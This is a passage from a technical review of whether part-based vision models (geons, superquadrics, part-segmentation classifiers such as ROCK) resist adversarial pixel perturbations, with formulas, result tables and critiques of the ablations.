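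They assumed that 85% of the locations along a correct outline would contain an edge, against 7% of locations elsewhere. Each location with an edge therefore added log(0.85/0.07) ≈ 2.5 to the score, and each one without an edge subtracted log(0.93/0.15) ≈ 1.8. Before the program accounted for the shape's plausibility, an outline needed edges along about 42% of its length to score better than plain background. An outline could therefore have gaps and still beat the background, which should help with occlusion. But the score counted edges whatever their cause, so a few well-placed painted lines could raise the score of a geon that was not there.

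Many wrong outlines also scored better than all the outlines close to them, so a search that only made small improvements could get stuck. Pilu and Fisher's program added random jumps, ran for 2,000 steps, and repeated the search for eight different kinds of view. In some tests they still set the starting position by hand. They used only 12 types of geon, because earlier work had found that a flat image does not contain enough information to recover an asymmetrical cross-section.

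Depth measurements made the task easier. *Obtaining Generic Parts from Range Images Using a Multi-View Representation* (Raja, 1992) identified twelve geon-like parts without perfect drawings or manual segmentation, but it used range images, which, unlike ordinary photographs, record the distance to a surface at each pixel.

A neural network can learn to find geons from examples instead of following rules about edges, but someone has to provide the examples. Maximov and Diane (2021), in *Object Recognition by a Minimally Pre-Trained System*, trained YOLO, a network that draws labelled boxes around objects, to detect 16 geons. They planned to describe an object by which sides of its geons touch. Neither rendered scenes of 10, 20 or 30 geons each nor about 150 hand-marked images were enough on their own. Training on both gave results that they considered acceptable, which they illustrated with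 example images. A network trained only on clean renderings may therefore miss geons in a photograph even without an attacker.

### Fitting superquadrics

Engineers also tried a different vocabulary, in which one formula covers bricks, cylinders, balls and the shapes in between. These solids are called superquadrics. Dickinson gives their surface in terms of two angles, a latitude η and a longitude ω:

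x = a₁ · (cos η)^e₁ · (cos ω)^e₂

y = a₂ · (cos η)^e₁ · (sin ω)^e₂

z = a₃ · (sin η)^e₁

If a sine or cosine is negative, the power applies to its absolute value and the minus sign stays. The numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃ set how far the solid extends from its centre in each direction. The exponent e₁ controls the vertical profile, and e₂ controls the horizontal cross-section. When both are 1, the solid is an ellipsoid, or a ball if a₁, a₂ and a₃ are equal. As an exponent approaches 0, its curve becomes square. A small e₁ with e₂ = 1 gives a cylinder, and two small exponents give a brick.

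For example, on a ball with all three sizes equal to 1, the surface point at latitude 45° and longitude 0° is (0.71, 0, 0.71). If e₁ falls to 0.1, the same angles give (0.97, 0, 0.97), almost at the corner of a square. Further parameters can taper, bend or twist the solid, and Dickinson puts the total at 10 to 20.

Because cos² + sin² = 1, the two angles can be eliminated:

F(x, y, z) = ( |x/a₁|^(2/e₂) + |y/a₂|^(2/e₂) )^(e₂/e₁) + |z/a₃|^(2/e₁)

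F equals 1 on the solid's surface, less than 1 inside it and more than 1 outside it. A fitting program can therefore calculate F for measured points on an object and adjust the parameters until the values are close to 1. This worked for range images, which supply far more points than there are parameters. It mostly failed for photographs, where the usable points lie only along edges and several solids can fit them equally well.

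Newer systems train a network to predict the parameters directly. A typical network takes a set of surface points or an image, and outputs the parameters of a fixed number of solids and the probability that the object needs each one. The loss measures the distance between the predicted surfaces and the true one, so nobody has to label the parts. Unlike the older programs, the network can learn from many objects what the hidden side of a shape usually looks like. Researchers usually judge these systems by how closely the solids fit the shape, but a close fit to an unaltered input is not evidence that the fit would stay close under attack.

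Such a network would be easy to test fairly in one respect. Its outputs vary smoothly with the input, so an attacker can follow the gradient through them, which the yes-or-no rules of Li and colleagues don't allow. But a smooth description still has to be converted into a category before it can serve as a part label, and Dickinson pointed out that superquadrics do not supply the categories. Pilu and Fisher, who used a similar squareness parameter, separated square from round cross-sections at about 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, a solid with a value of 0.51 counts as round, and an attacker who lowers the estimate by 0.02 makes it square. Clear bricks and cylinders are further from the threshold, but how much this protects them depends on how far a perturbation can move the estimate.

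### Universal solids and named parts

Geons and superquadrics describe every class of object with the same few solids. Li et al. and Sitawarin et al. instead trained their classifiers on named parts, such as "bird's head", that people had outlined in the training photographs. Results for one kind of part may not apply to the other, because the labels carry different information.

A bird's head is almost enough to determine the class, so an attacker may need to change little else. But a cylinder could belong to a mug, a lamp or a tractor, so the class depends on the other parts and how they fit together. Few of the possible combinations of geons are known objects, so a random error in one geon would usually produce a description that matches no known object exactly, and the nearest one might still be right. However, an attacker can aim for a similar object, such as a bucket instead of a mug.

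Named parts are easier to find in photographs than geons are. A detector for birds' heads can use feathers, beaks and eyes as well as shape, while a geon detector should respond to shape alone. This makes named parts more practical for recognising animals and for telling similar breeds apart, but it also lets the detector rely on fine texture, which a small perturbation can alter. Geon detectors can be vulnerable too, even though their labels describe shapes. Without adversarial training, Yamada and colleagues' network could not reliably identify even a single geon on a black background under attack.

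Universal parts such as geons have an advantage with new objects. Adding an animal to a named-part model may mean defining and outlining its parts, whereas a geon model could describe the animal with solids it already detects. Every class would also supply training examples for the same detectors. To find out which kind of part gives more robustness, researchers would need to train both kinds of classifier on the same photographs and attack them in the same way. They would also have to label the geons in those photographs, and people disagree more easily about which solid a dog's head resembles than about where the head is.

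## Teaching networks to segment parts, and the effect on small pixel perturbations

People have outlined named parts in many thousands of photographs, which nobody has done for geons. A part-based model can therefore learn from real images, and researchers can attack it as they would any whole-image network. Sitawarin and colleagues trained and attacked such models mainly on PartImageNet, a set of 24,095 ImageNet photographs with two to five outlined parts per object, such as a quadruped's head, body, feet and tail. The photographs come from 158 ImageNet categories, sorted into 11 broad groups such as quadrupeds and reptiles, and the model had to predict the group.

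### A segmenter and a tiny classifier

The first stage of the model is a segmenter, a standard network called DeepLabv3+. It gives every pixel a score for each part of each class, and one for background. The second stage, the very small classifier, receives only these scores, arranged as maps. The whole model has 26.7 million weights and the baseline, a whole-image network called ResNet-50, has 25.6 million, so size is unlikely to explain a difference in accuracy.

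The maps are large, and Sitawarin and colleagues focused on two ways of compressing them. The downsampled version first turns the scores at each pixel into probabilities, so that a few pixels with extreme scores cannot outweigh the rest. It then averages each map within each cell of a 4 by 4 grid. In a 224 by 224 image, each cell covers 56 by 56 pixels.

The bounding-box version reduces each part to five numbers: a score for its presence, two coordinates for its centre, and its spread in height and width. If pᵢ(h) is the share of part i that lies in row h, the vertical centre and spread are

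cᵢ = Σₕ pᵢ(h) · h

σᵢ = √( Σₕ pᵢ(h) · (h − cᵢ)² )

If half of a bird's head lay in row 60 and half in row 80, its vertical centre would be 70 and its spread 10. The same calculation over columns gives the horizontal values. Twenty numbers describe a quadruped's four parts.

The two stages learn together, from a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − c) · L_class + c · L_parts

L_class penalises a wrong label for the image, L_parts penalises wrong labels for its pixels, and c, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. During adversarial training, PGD alters the image to increase only L_class. The model then learns from both losses on the altered image, so the segmenter learns to find parts in attacked images.

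### Results at 8/255

Without adversarial training, the parts gave no protection. The bounding-box model classified 95.4% of clean images correctly and the baseline 92.9%, but AutoAttack reduced both to 0.0%. Yamada and colleagues found the same with 3D pretraining on geons. The useful comparison is therefore between adversarial training with and without parts.

Sitawarin and colleagues also used a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. It asks the network for the right label on clean images instead of attacked ones, and adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's probabilities. For the part model, the loss becomes

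L = (1 − c) · L_class(x) + c · L_parts(x′) + β · KL( f(x), f(x′) )

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the attacked one, and f gives the class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. A larger β puts more weight on resisting attacks, but usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Researchers can therefore vary β until two models have the same clean accuracy, then compare how well they resist attack.

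The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. Cityscapes is a set of street scenes, from which the researchers cut out people and vehicles. They also used 3,662 photographs in five classes from PASCAL-Part.

| Images | Training | ResNet-50 | Bounding-box part model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet | ordinary adversarial | 74.7 / 37.7 | 86.5 / 39.2 |
| PartImageNet | TRADES | 90.6 / 7.7 | 90.8 / 24.1 |
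| Cityscapes | ordinary adversarial | 79.5 / 68.4 | 94.2 / 69.9 |
| Cityscapes | TRADES | 96.7 / 52.5 | 97.1 / 63.0 |
| PASCAL-Part | ordinary adversarial | 47.1 / 37.8 | 52.2 / 38.5 |
| PASCAL-Part | TRADES | 80.2 / 12.6 | 88.5 / 29.5 |

With ordinary adversarial training on PartImageNet, clean accuracy rose by nearly 12 points and adversarial accuracy by only 1.5. The adversarial gain is small partly because the researchers tried nine values of c and chose to report a model whose adversarial accuracy was close to the baseline's, so that the clean accuracies would be comparable. But the other settings they list for this network and amount of data do not exceed 40% adversarial accuracy either.

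The TRADES result looks much more impressive, because adversarial accuracy tripled at the same clean accuracy. It comes from one end of the range, though, where β is small and the baseline has almost no robustness left. The full sweep over β gives a better picture:

| Clean accuracy, both models | ResNet-50 under attack | Bounding-box model under attack |
|---|---|---|
| about 91% | 7.7% | 24.1% |
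| about 88% | 22.9% | 35.3% |
| about 85% | 27.5% | 39.0% |

The part model beats the baseline by a large margin in every row. Some of that margin may come from TRADES, which seems to have worked poorly for the baseline. At a clean accuracy of about 74%, the baseline had an adversarial accuracy of 30.5% with TRADES and 37.7% with ordinary adversarial training. The part model did almost as well with TRADES as with ordinary adversarial training.

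Learning to segment parts therefore lets a classifier become robust while losing less clean accuracy. The gain in robustness is considerable when a designer needs 85% clean accuracy, but only one or two points when the designer accepts 75% to get the highest possible adversarial accuracy.

### Attacks aimed at the segmenter

AutoAttack targets only the final label, so it might miss weaknesses in the part detector. Sitawarin and colleagues tried two ways of exploiting such weaknesses in the downsampled model.

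One attack ran PGD on a mixture of the two losses, to damage the part maps and the class label together. It was weaker than plain PGD, which cut accuracy to 45.4%. With 90% of the weight on the part maps, the mixed attack cut accuracy only to 57.5%. An attacker can change the pixels only by a limited amount, and the mixed attack uses some of that change on errors in the part maps that do not affect the label.

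The other attack had two stages. The first ignored the class and altered the image until the segmenter produced a bad map, for example one copied from an object of another class. The second started from that image and tried to change the predicted label as usual. The most effective of four versions lowered accuracy to 44.0%, slightly lower than plain PGD did, but AutoAttack had already lowered it to 39.4%.

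These failures would mean little if the model masked its gradients, so the researchers also checked for masking. Accuracy fell to 13.6% at a perturbation size of 16/255 and to 1.1% at 32/255, as expected of a working attack. A black-box attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 71.0%, far higher than under the gradient-based attacks. If the gradients were misleading, the black-box attack should have lowered accuracy more than the gradient-based ones did. The 39% figure is therefore probably close to the model's true accuracy under attack.

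The segmenter is robust because of adversarial training. Under PGD attacks on the part maps themselves, a normally trained segmenter labelled fewer than 10% of pixels correctly, while an adversarially trained one labelled more than 60% correctly.

When an attack succeeded, most of the object's pixels in the segmentation map changed to parts of the wrong class, as when a bird's head and torso become a dog's. The outlines of the parts and the boundary between object and background stayed roughly where they were. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that these stable outlines account for the model's robustness. That is possible, but the outlines did not prevent misclassification in these images, where a single perturbation relabelled all the parts at once.

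Shared labels, such as one "head" for both birds and dogs, would stop the classifier from reading the class directly from the part labels. It would then have to rely on the shape and arrangement of the parts, and this model hardly uses arrangement because a label such as "bird's head" already identifies the class. Sitawarin and colleagues varied the grid in the downsampled version from 128 by 128 down to a single cell, which records how much of each part is present but not where it is. Clean accuracy was 84.3% with the finest grid and 83.9% with the single cell, and adversarial accuracy was 40.0% and 39.9%.

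### What the part labels contribute

The model differs from ResNet-50 in both its architecture and its extra labels. To separate their effects, Sitawarin and colleagues set L_parts to zero and trained the same architecture on class labels alone, so the segmenter's maps no longer had to correspond to parts. They also tried labels that take less work to produce, such as an outline of the whole object. All the models below had ordinary adversarial training on PartImageNet.

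| Model | Labels besides the class | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 74.7 | 37.7 |
| Downsampled | none | 76.9 | 39.6 |
| Downsampled | outline of the object | 83.5 | 39.2 |
| Downsampled | box around each part | 84.1 | 39.7 |
| Downsampled | outline of each part | 85.6 | 39.4 |
| Bounding-box | none | 78.1 | 39.9 |
| Bounding-box | centre of each part | 82.6 | 39.7 |
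| Bounding-box | outline of each part | 86.5 | 39.2 |

Sitawarin and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement comes from the part annotations, which is true of clean accuracy but not of adversarial accuracy. Adversarial accuracy is the same to within a point in every row except the first. The bounding-box model is slightly more accurate under attack without part labels (39.9%) than with them (39.2%). The gain of about two points over ResNet-50 comes from the architecture, which a network can have without representing any parts.

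Even the gain in clean accuracy came mainly from outlining the whole object, which added 6.6 points in the downsampled model. Dividing the object into parts added another 2.1 points. Much of the benefit may come from learning which pixels belong to the object. In a separate test with normally trained networks, the researchers put objects on backgrounds from other classes, and the part models scored 65.1% against 58.6% for ResNet-50.

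The ablation used ordinary adversarial training, but the large differences in robustness appeared under TRADES. The part labels probably contributed to those differences, since eight extra points of clean accuracy leave more room to trade accuracy for robustness. But without a TRADES run on the unlabelled architecture, it is unclear how much the labels contributed to the rise from 7.7% to 24.1%.

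Adding photographs raised adversarial accuracy more than adding part labels did. Doubling the training set to 40,000 images raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 37.7% to 41.9%. The downsampled model also improved, to 44.5%, and kept its lead. For that run, people outlined parts in only 2,000 of the images. A segmentation network trained on those 2,000 labelled the other 38,000, so the method needs far less hand labelling than it first appears to.

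### Part labels for all of ImageNet

Classifying images into eleven broad groups, most of them animals, is an easy test. To find out whether part labels help on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, had people outline parts in 100 training photographs per category. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours drawing about 406,000 part outlines on the 100,000 images. An extended version of the paper, *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), added tests of segmentation and of learning from few examples.

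Choosing the parts was harder than for animals. The researchers used part lists from Wikidata where they could, which gave a hammer a handle, a striker and a hammerhead. Otherwise they asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. Some categories, such as the flatworm, have no obvious parts, so the researchers treated the whole animal as one part. In almost half of the images, people outlined only one or two parts. The final vocabulary has about 3,300 parts, nearly all specific to a single category, unlike Biederman's 36 geons, which many categories share.

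The 100,000 images are about a thirteenth of ImageNet's training set. Li, Liu and colleagues trained a segmentation network on them and used it to generate part labels, called pseudo-labels, for the rest. Since the class of every training image is known, they could discard labels for parts the object can't have, such as a radio's button on a cat.

Their classifier is an ordinary ResNet-50 with a few small side layers added for training. The side layers predict the part map from the network's internal features at three depths, on grids of 7 by 7, 14 by 14 and 28 by 28 cells. Links from the deeper levels to the shallower ones carry information about what the object is. The training loss is the class loss plus the part loss, weighted equally. This encourages the network to build features from which a simple layer can predict the parts. After training, the researchers remove the side layers,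 leaving a network with the same size and structure as the baseline.

They trained both networks against perturbations within 4/255 and tested them with AutoAttack on 10,000 images. They also tested them against types of attack not covered in training, including one that caps the sum of the changes (L1). The middle column is a control in which the side layers had to predict only the object's outline.

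| Attack | No extra labels | Object outlines | Part outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.1 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 38.1 | 37.3 | 39.1 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 12.6 | not reported | 13.6 |
| L1, 75 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| L2, 2 | 21.6 | 23.6 | 24.3 |

Part labels improved every figure slightly. The average accuracy over the four attacks rose from 19.3% to 20.8%, and Li, Liu and colleagues put the 95% margin of error for that average at less than half a point. A single accuracy near 38% on 10,000 images has a margin of about one point, which is as large as the gain at 4/255. That gain is still probably real, because accuracy also rose under the other attacks and a different network gained 0.9 points on a 200-category subset of ImageNet. These margins do not include the variation between training runs.

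The largest gain against an attack was 2.7 points, under the L2 attack, and object outlines alone accounted for 2.0 of those points. At 4/255, however, object outlines made the network slightly worse than the baseline, and only part outlines made it better. This is the clearest evidence in either project that dividing the object into parts has some value against small perturbations, though it rests on a difference of 1.8 points.

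The gain also depended heavily on the design. Accuracy at 4/255 was 36.9% with side layers at only the deepest level, 37.1% with them at the two deepest, and 36.9% with them at all three but no links between levels. All three variants used part labels, yet they did worse than the baseline, which used none. Training on the hand-made outlines alone, without pseudo-labels, lowered accuracy to 33.0%, and the researchers suspect the model overfitted to the annotated images. The published model is the best of several, so its one-point lead may be partly due to selection.

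Li, Liu and colleagues also trained the two-stage design of Sitawarin and colleagues on the full ImageNet. The model needed 60.9 million weights because it has to produce a map for each of the thousands of parts. It reached 67.3% accuracy on clean images and 38.7% under perturbations of up to 4/255. Its clean accuracy was 0.2 points higher than ResNet-50's, compared with a lead of 11 or 12 points for two-stage models on PartImageNet.

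The smaller gain is most likely due to the larger amount of data, although other things also changed between the two experiments, including the number of classes and the budget. With 20,000 training images, an outline gives the network a lot of information about where to look. With 1.3 million, it can learn most of that from the class labels. Doubling the PartImageNet training set had already reduced the lead in clean accuracy from 10.9 points to 9.4.

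### A way of recognising objects, or extra teaching?

In these experiments, part labels seem to help mainly as extra supervision during training, whereas Biederman's theory suggests that robustness should come from recognising an object through its parts. The multi-scale network of Li, Liu and colleagues works as a whole-image network when attacked. Its features may still contain information about parts, since a simple layer was able to predict the parts from them during training, but its final decision does not have to use that information. It still did slightly better than the two-stage model, whose decision must use information about parts.

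When Sitawarin and colleagues gave their tiny classifier the photograph as well as the part maps, the model became worse. At one setting of c, clean accuracy was 82.2% and adversarial accuracy 37.7%, against 85.6% and 39.4% for the best model without the photograph. They had predicted this, reasoning that an attacker could bypass the segmenter and reach the weaker classifier directly. So forcing all the information through the maps helps a little. But the architecture trained without part labels has the same bottleneck and the same adversarial accuracy, which suggests that the bottleneck matters more than whether the information passing through it represents parts.

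If part labels taught networks to recognise objects as people do, the networks should also make more humanlike mistakes. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this on distorted images that people had also classified. They used error consistency, which measures how often a network and a person are both right or both wrong on an image, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. For example, two independent observers who are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images by chance. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

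| Training | No part labels | Part labels |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.195 | 0.204 |
| Adversarial | 0.252 | 0.261 |

Part labels added 0.009 in each case, and adversarial training added 0.057. Li, Liu and colleagues take the combined result as evidence that part-based reasoning reflects human vision. Most of the improvement came from adversarial training, which involves no parts, and 0.261 is still far below 1.

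Adversarial training by itself also does not make a network classify as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes 1,008 generated images on which pairs of robust networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two labels. On images designed around a particular network, that network's label matched a person's choice about half the time, no better than guessing. The majority choice of other people matched it about 86% of the time.

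### Why finer labels might help

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose a theory of why more detailed labels could make a network more robust, even if it doesn't recognise objects by their parts. The theory concerns what a network does when one label covers several different kinds of thing.

Suppose a network must separate animals from vehicles, and the animals are cats, dogs and birds. It could learn a separate detector for each and classify an image as an animal if any detector responds. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, ordinary training produces a single blended detector instead. The blended detector classifies clean images almost perfectly but is much easier to attack than the separate ones.

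In their setting, an image is a list of d numbers, and the images fall into k clusters. Each cluster has a centre μⱼ of length √d, and all the centres are at right angles to one another. Say half of the clusters are animals and half are vehicles. A small two-layer network trained on the two labels ends up close to a multiple of

f(x) = ReLU(w₊ · x) − ReLU(w₋ · x)

where w₊ is the sum of all the animal centres, w₋ is the sum of all the vehicle centres, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The answer is "animal" when f is positive.

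Take an image at the centre of the cat cluster. It matches one of the centres in w₊ and none in w₋, so the first term is d and the second is 0. The attacker now subtracts a fraction 1/k of every animal centre and adds 1/k of every vehicle centre. Each change is small, but the network adds them all up. The first term falls to d/2, the second rises to d/2, and the network is at the point of changing its answer. Because the centres are at right angles, the overall size of the perturbation, measured by L2, is only

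√( k · (1/k)² · d ) = √(d/k)

A network with a separate detector for each cluster would not add up these fragments, so the attacker would have to move the image roughly halfway to a vehicle cluster, a distance of √(d/2). With d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and k = 10, that distance is about 39, compared with about 17.5 for the network that adds up the fragments. The gap grows with the number of clusters under each label.

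Li, Pan and colleagues then proved that the same kind of training finds the separate detectors if the labels name the cluster, and that the network stays robust when its answers are merged back into two classes. They also constructed a network that names every cluster correctly but is still easy to attack, so the labels alone do not guarantee robustness. In their setting, gradient descent happens to avoid that solution because it starts from very small weights.

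In tests on real images, a network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with its predictions then merged into two groups, resisted L2 attacks better than one trained directly on the two groups. The same was true for handwritten digits, where the task was to tell odd from even. None of these networks had adversarial training.

Li, Pan and colleagues cite both part-label projects as consistent with their theory, but the projects fit it only loosely. The theory's finer labels are subclasses, such as "cat" within "animal", whereas a part outline marks where something is within one image. In PartImageNet, the labels that correspond to the theory are the 158 original categories, which are lost when they are merged into 11 broad groups. A good test would be to train a network on the 158 categories without part outlines, then merge its predictions into the 11 groups. If that helped as much as training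 with the outlines, the benefit would not be specific to parts.

The theory also predicts that finer labels help without adversarial training, but the normally trained part models scored 0.0% under AutoAttack. This test could have missed a small benefit, because 8/255 is a large perturbation for a network with no other defence.

One of their side experiments may explain why part labels add so little to adversarial accuracy. On synthetic data, adversarial training on the two coarse labels also pushed the network towards separate detectors, though less completely than finer labels did. If this happens with photographs too, adversarial training already produces much of the separation that part labels would otherwise provide.

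### Beside the strongest whole-image networks

The one-point gain on ImageNet is small compared with what researchers have achieved without part labels. The first two rows below come from Li, Liu and colleagues, and the others from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026). All are AutoAttack results at 4/255.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | Adversarial |
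|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 67.1 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50 with part labels | 25.6 | 67.8 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

The last four results come from a sample of 1,000 images, so each could be off by about three points, which is small compared with the 23-point gap between Swin-L and the part-supervised network. Swin-L has nearly eight times as many weights, a newer design and a longer training schedule, so the comparison is not evidence against part labels themselves. It does show that part labels are not the first thing to try for someone who can use a larger network. *VanillaBench* reports an average adversarial accuracy of 46.7% for the 30 ImageNet models on the standard leaderboard, which is also higher than that of the part-supervised ResNet-50.

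Changes to training can match the gain from part labels even with a network of the same size. Li, Liu and colleagues improved their baseline's training recipe before adding any parts, and this alone raised accuracy from 36.6%, the result for the best earlier ResNet-50 in their comparison, to 38.1%. *Generalist++* (2025) combines normal and adversarial training. On a ResNet-50, it raised adversarial accuracy at 4/255 by 0.92 points and clean accuracy by about 1.5 points, without any extra labels.

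Robust networks still lose a lot of accuracy on clean images, and part labels might still reduce that loss. According to VanillaBench, the 30 ImageNet models are on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than the same architectures with normal training. On PartImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 18 points for ResNet-50 but only 9 for the bounding-box model. On the full ImageNet, part labels recovered less than one point. They are therefore most promising where training images are scarce and someone can outline the parts in a few thousand of them. It is unknown whether they would help a network as strong as Swin-L, because Li, Liu and colleagues ran their ImageNet experiments on ResNet-50.

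## Explicit spatial relations between parts

Sitawarin and colleagues' tiny classifier received the position of every part but hardly used it, because a label such as "bird's head" already identifies the class. Other researchers have built the arrangement of parts into the model, so that parts count towards a class only if they are arranged correctly. Whole-image networks tend to be insensitive to changes in arrangement, so an explicit check could detect changes that they miss.

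Checking the spatial arrangement of parts adds an obstacle for attackers, but they can also target the arrangement itself. An attacker who can make a bird's head appear detached from its body may not need to disguise either part.

### Two earlier models

In 1992 John Hummel and Biederman built a neural network that turns a line drawing into geons and relations. Their main problem was keeping track of which relation belongs to which geon. If the units for "brick", "cone", "above" and "below" are all active, the object could be a cone on a brick or a brick on a cone. Hummel and Biederman used timing to tell them apart. The units that describe one geon fire together, at different moments from the units for the other geon. If "cone" fires in step with "above", and "brick" in step with "below", the cone is on top. Units further up the network learn to respond to such combinations. If the units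 for two geons happen to fire together, the network mixes up the geons' properties. The network shows how a relation can be represented separately from the parts it connects, but it worked only on line drawings, so it provides no evidence about pixel perturbations.

Deformable part models, which engineers used widely around 2010 to find objects in photographs, treat arrangement as a matter of degree. Each part has a template and a usual position relative to the whole object. In simplified form, the score of a candidate object is

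score = Σᵢ mᵢ(pᵢ) − Σᵢ ( aᵢ · dxᵢ² + bᵢ · dyᵢ² )

Here mᵢ(pᵢ) is how well the image at position pᵢ matches the template of part i, dxᵢ and dyᵢ are the part's horizontal and vertical distances from its usual position, and aᵢ and bᵢ set the penalties for those distances. The program places each part where the match minus the penalty is highest. Suppose a car's wheel has a match of 5 two cells to the left of its usual position, with a = 0.5. It contributes 5 − 0.5 × 2² = 3 there, so the program would choose the usual position if the match there were 4.

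An attacker cannot change the penalty for displacement, but can try to create a false match where there is no penalty. These models went out of use because, as Li and colleagues note, they were less accurate than neural networks. Their templates were simple summaries of local edges, much less discriminating than the features a network learns.

### From part maps to a score

Li and colleagues combined a modern part segmenter with handwritten rules about which parts should touch. They call the model ROCK, for "Recognizing Object by Components with human prior Knowledge". It classifies an image in five steps:

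1. The segmenter, a slightly modified ResNet-50, divides the image into a grid of 28 by 28 cells, each covering 8 by 8 pixels. For every cell, it gives a probability for each part of each class and for background. These add up to 1.
2. The program draws a separate part map for each class. In the bird map, a cell is background if the background probability is at least as high as the probabilities of all the bird parts together. Otherwise it gets the label of the most probable bird part.
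3. For each part, the program keeps only the largest connected region and discards the rest as probable mistakes.
4. It checks the class's list of links. Two parts are linked if their regions together form one connected region.
5. It adds up the links it has found, weighted by how common they are in the training images.

The score of class c is

S_c = Σᵣ Nᵣ · match(r) · Pᵣ / Σᵣ Nᵣ

where r runs over the class's rules, Nᵣ is the number of training images in which the link occurs, and match(r) is 1 if the program finds the link and 0 if it does not. Pᵣ is the confidence, which is the sum of the part probabilities over all the cells in the two regions. Because it is a sum and not an average, large parts count for more, and a bird's torso counts again for every link it belongs to.

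In an example with invented numbers, a segmenter processes a photograph of a bird whose legs are hidden. It gives the bird's head an average probability of 0.6 over 20 cells, for a total of 12, and the torso 0.7 over 50 cells, for a total of 35. The wing covers 30 cells at an average of 0.5, but a gap separates it from the torso. The segmenter also gives dog parts a probability of 0.3 in the head cells and 0.2 in the torso cells.

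| Class | Rule | Weight | Linked? | Confidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | head and torso | 0.5 | yes | 12 + 35 = 47 | 23.5 |
| Bird | torso and wing | 0.3 | no | – | 0 |
| Bird | torso and leg | 0.2 | no | – | 0 |
| Dog | head and torso | 0.6 | yes | 6 + 10 = 16 | 9.6 |
| Dog | torso and leg | 0.4 | no | – | 0 |

The bird wins by 23.5 to 9.6, even though only one of its three links is present.

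Now suppose an attacker alters a single line of cells between the head and the torso, so that background has a probability of 0.2 there, bird parts 0.1 and dog parts 0.7. The line becomes background in the bird map, which separates the head from the torso, but the two still touch in the dog map. The bird's score drops to zero and the label becomes "dog", although the segmenter's probabilities are unchanged across nearly all of the bird. A model that added up the probabilities would still label the image "bird" by a wide margin. Requiring parts to touch can therefore make a classifier easier to fool if the attacker knows which cells to alter.

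### How much each piece contributes

Li and colleagues tested ROCK on three sets of images. Pascal-Part-C has 8,609 photographs in ten classes, such as cat, bus and aeroplane, with 37 kinds of part. PartImageNet-C has 20,509 photographs in 125 categories. They removed categories whose part labels did not suit segmentation, such as cars with tiny side mirrors. The third set, Face-Body, only requires the model to tell faces from bodies, which they regarded as a toy problem.

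An ablation compares four versions of the model. The first segments whole objects and chooses the class with the highest total confidence. The second does the same with parts. The third adds the rules with equal weights, and the fourth uses weights based on frequency. None of these models had adversarial training. The table gives accuracies in per cent under 40 steps of PGD. Its first row shows the whole-image network that has the same backbone as ROCK.

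| Model | Pascal-Part-C: clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | PartImageNet-C: clean | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image network | 80.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 23.1 | 5.4 |
| Object masks only | 82.2 | 14.4 | 2.8 | 66.0 | 24.9 | 6.0 |
| Parts, no rules | 84.8 | 19.4 | 1.7 | 69.8 | 27.9 | 8.8 |
| Parts and rules | 81.1 | 27.5 | 8.1 | 66.5 | 30.9 | 10.7 |
| Parts and weighted rules | 80.7 | 28.2 | 8.6 | 66.7 | 31.3 | 10.7 |

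On Pascal-Part-C at 1/255, segmenting the object adds 9 points of accuracy, dividing it into parts adds 5, and the linkage rules add 8.1. The weights add 0.7, which is too little to matter because the test set has only about 860 images, giving each accuracy near 28% a margin of error of about three points. The rules help less on PartImageNet-C, where they add 3 points at 0.5/255 and 1.9 at 1/255. They also lower clean accuracy by more than three points on both datasets, probably because, as Li and colleagues suggest, the segmenter learns without the rules, which are applied only afterwards.

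The rules do not seem to depend on human knowledge. Li and colleagues also replaced the hand-drawn parts with regions found by an unsupervised program, for 45 categories where the regions looked reasonable. Nobody could write rules for these unnamed regions, so the researchers treated two regions as linked if they touched in 90% of the training images. Under attack at 1/255, this model scored 19.6%, compared with 22.6% with hand-drawn parts and at most 8.0% for the whole-image networks. Its accuracy on clean images was 61.0%, compared with 69.1% with hand-drawn parts.

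Regions with no assigned meaning, joined by rules derived from counting, gave most of the benefit. This helps anyone who cannot afford part labels, but it casts some doubt on the idea that ROCK is robust because it encodes what a bird looks like.

Li and colleagues found that ROCK relies more on shape than whole-image networks do. When they gave images of people the texture of dogs and allowed only those two answers, ResNet-50 chose "person" for 22.8% and ROCK for 45.9%, so ROCK still followed texture slightly more often than shape. ROCK also kept its advantage under attack when a small transformer replaced the convolutional network, with accuracy at 1/255 on Pascal-Part-C rising from 15.8% to 27.0%.

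### Five attacks on the rules

Because match(r) has no gradient, Li and colleagues aimed their five adaptive attacks at other steps of the model. Four damage the part maps by pushing every cell towards a false label or away from the correct one. The fifth, called the importance attack, leaves match(r) out of the calculation and attacks the rest of the class score, including the rule weights.

The table shows ROCK's accuracy on Pascal-Part-C under each. The last column is for a version with ordinary adversarial training.

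| Attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 8/255, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 29.0 | 8.6 | 40.1 |
| Labels of another image | 36.5 | 8.8 | 42.4 |
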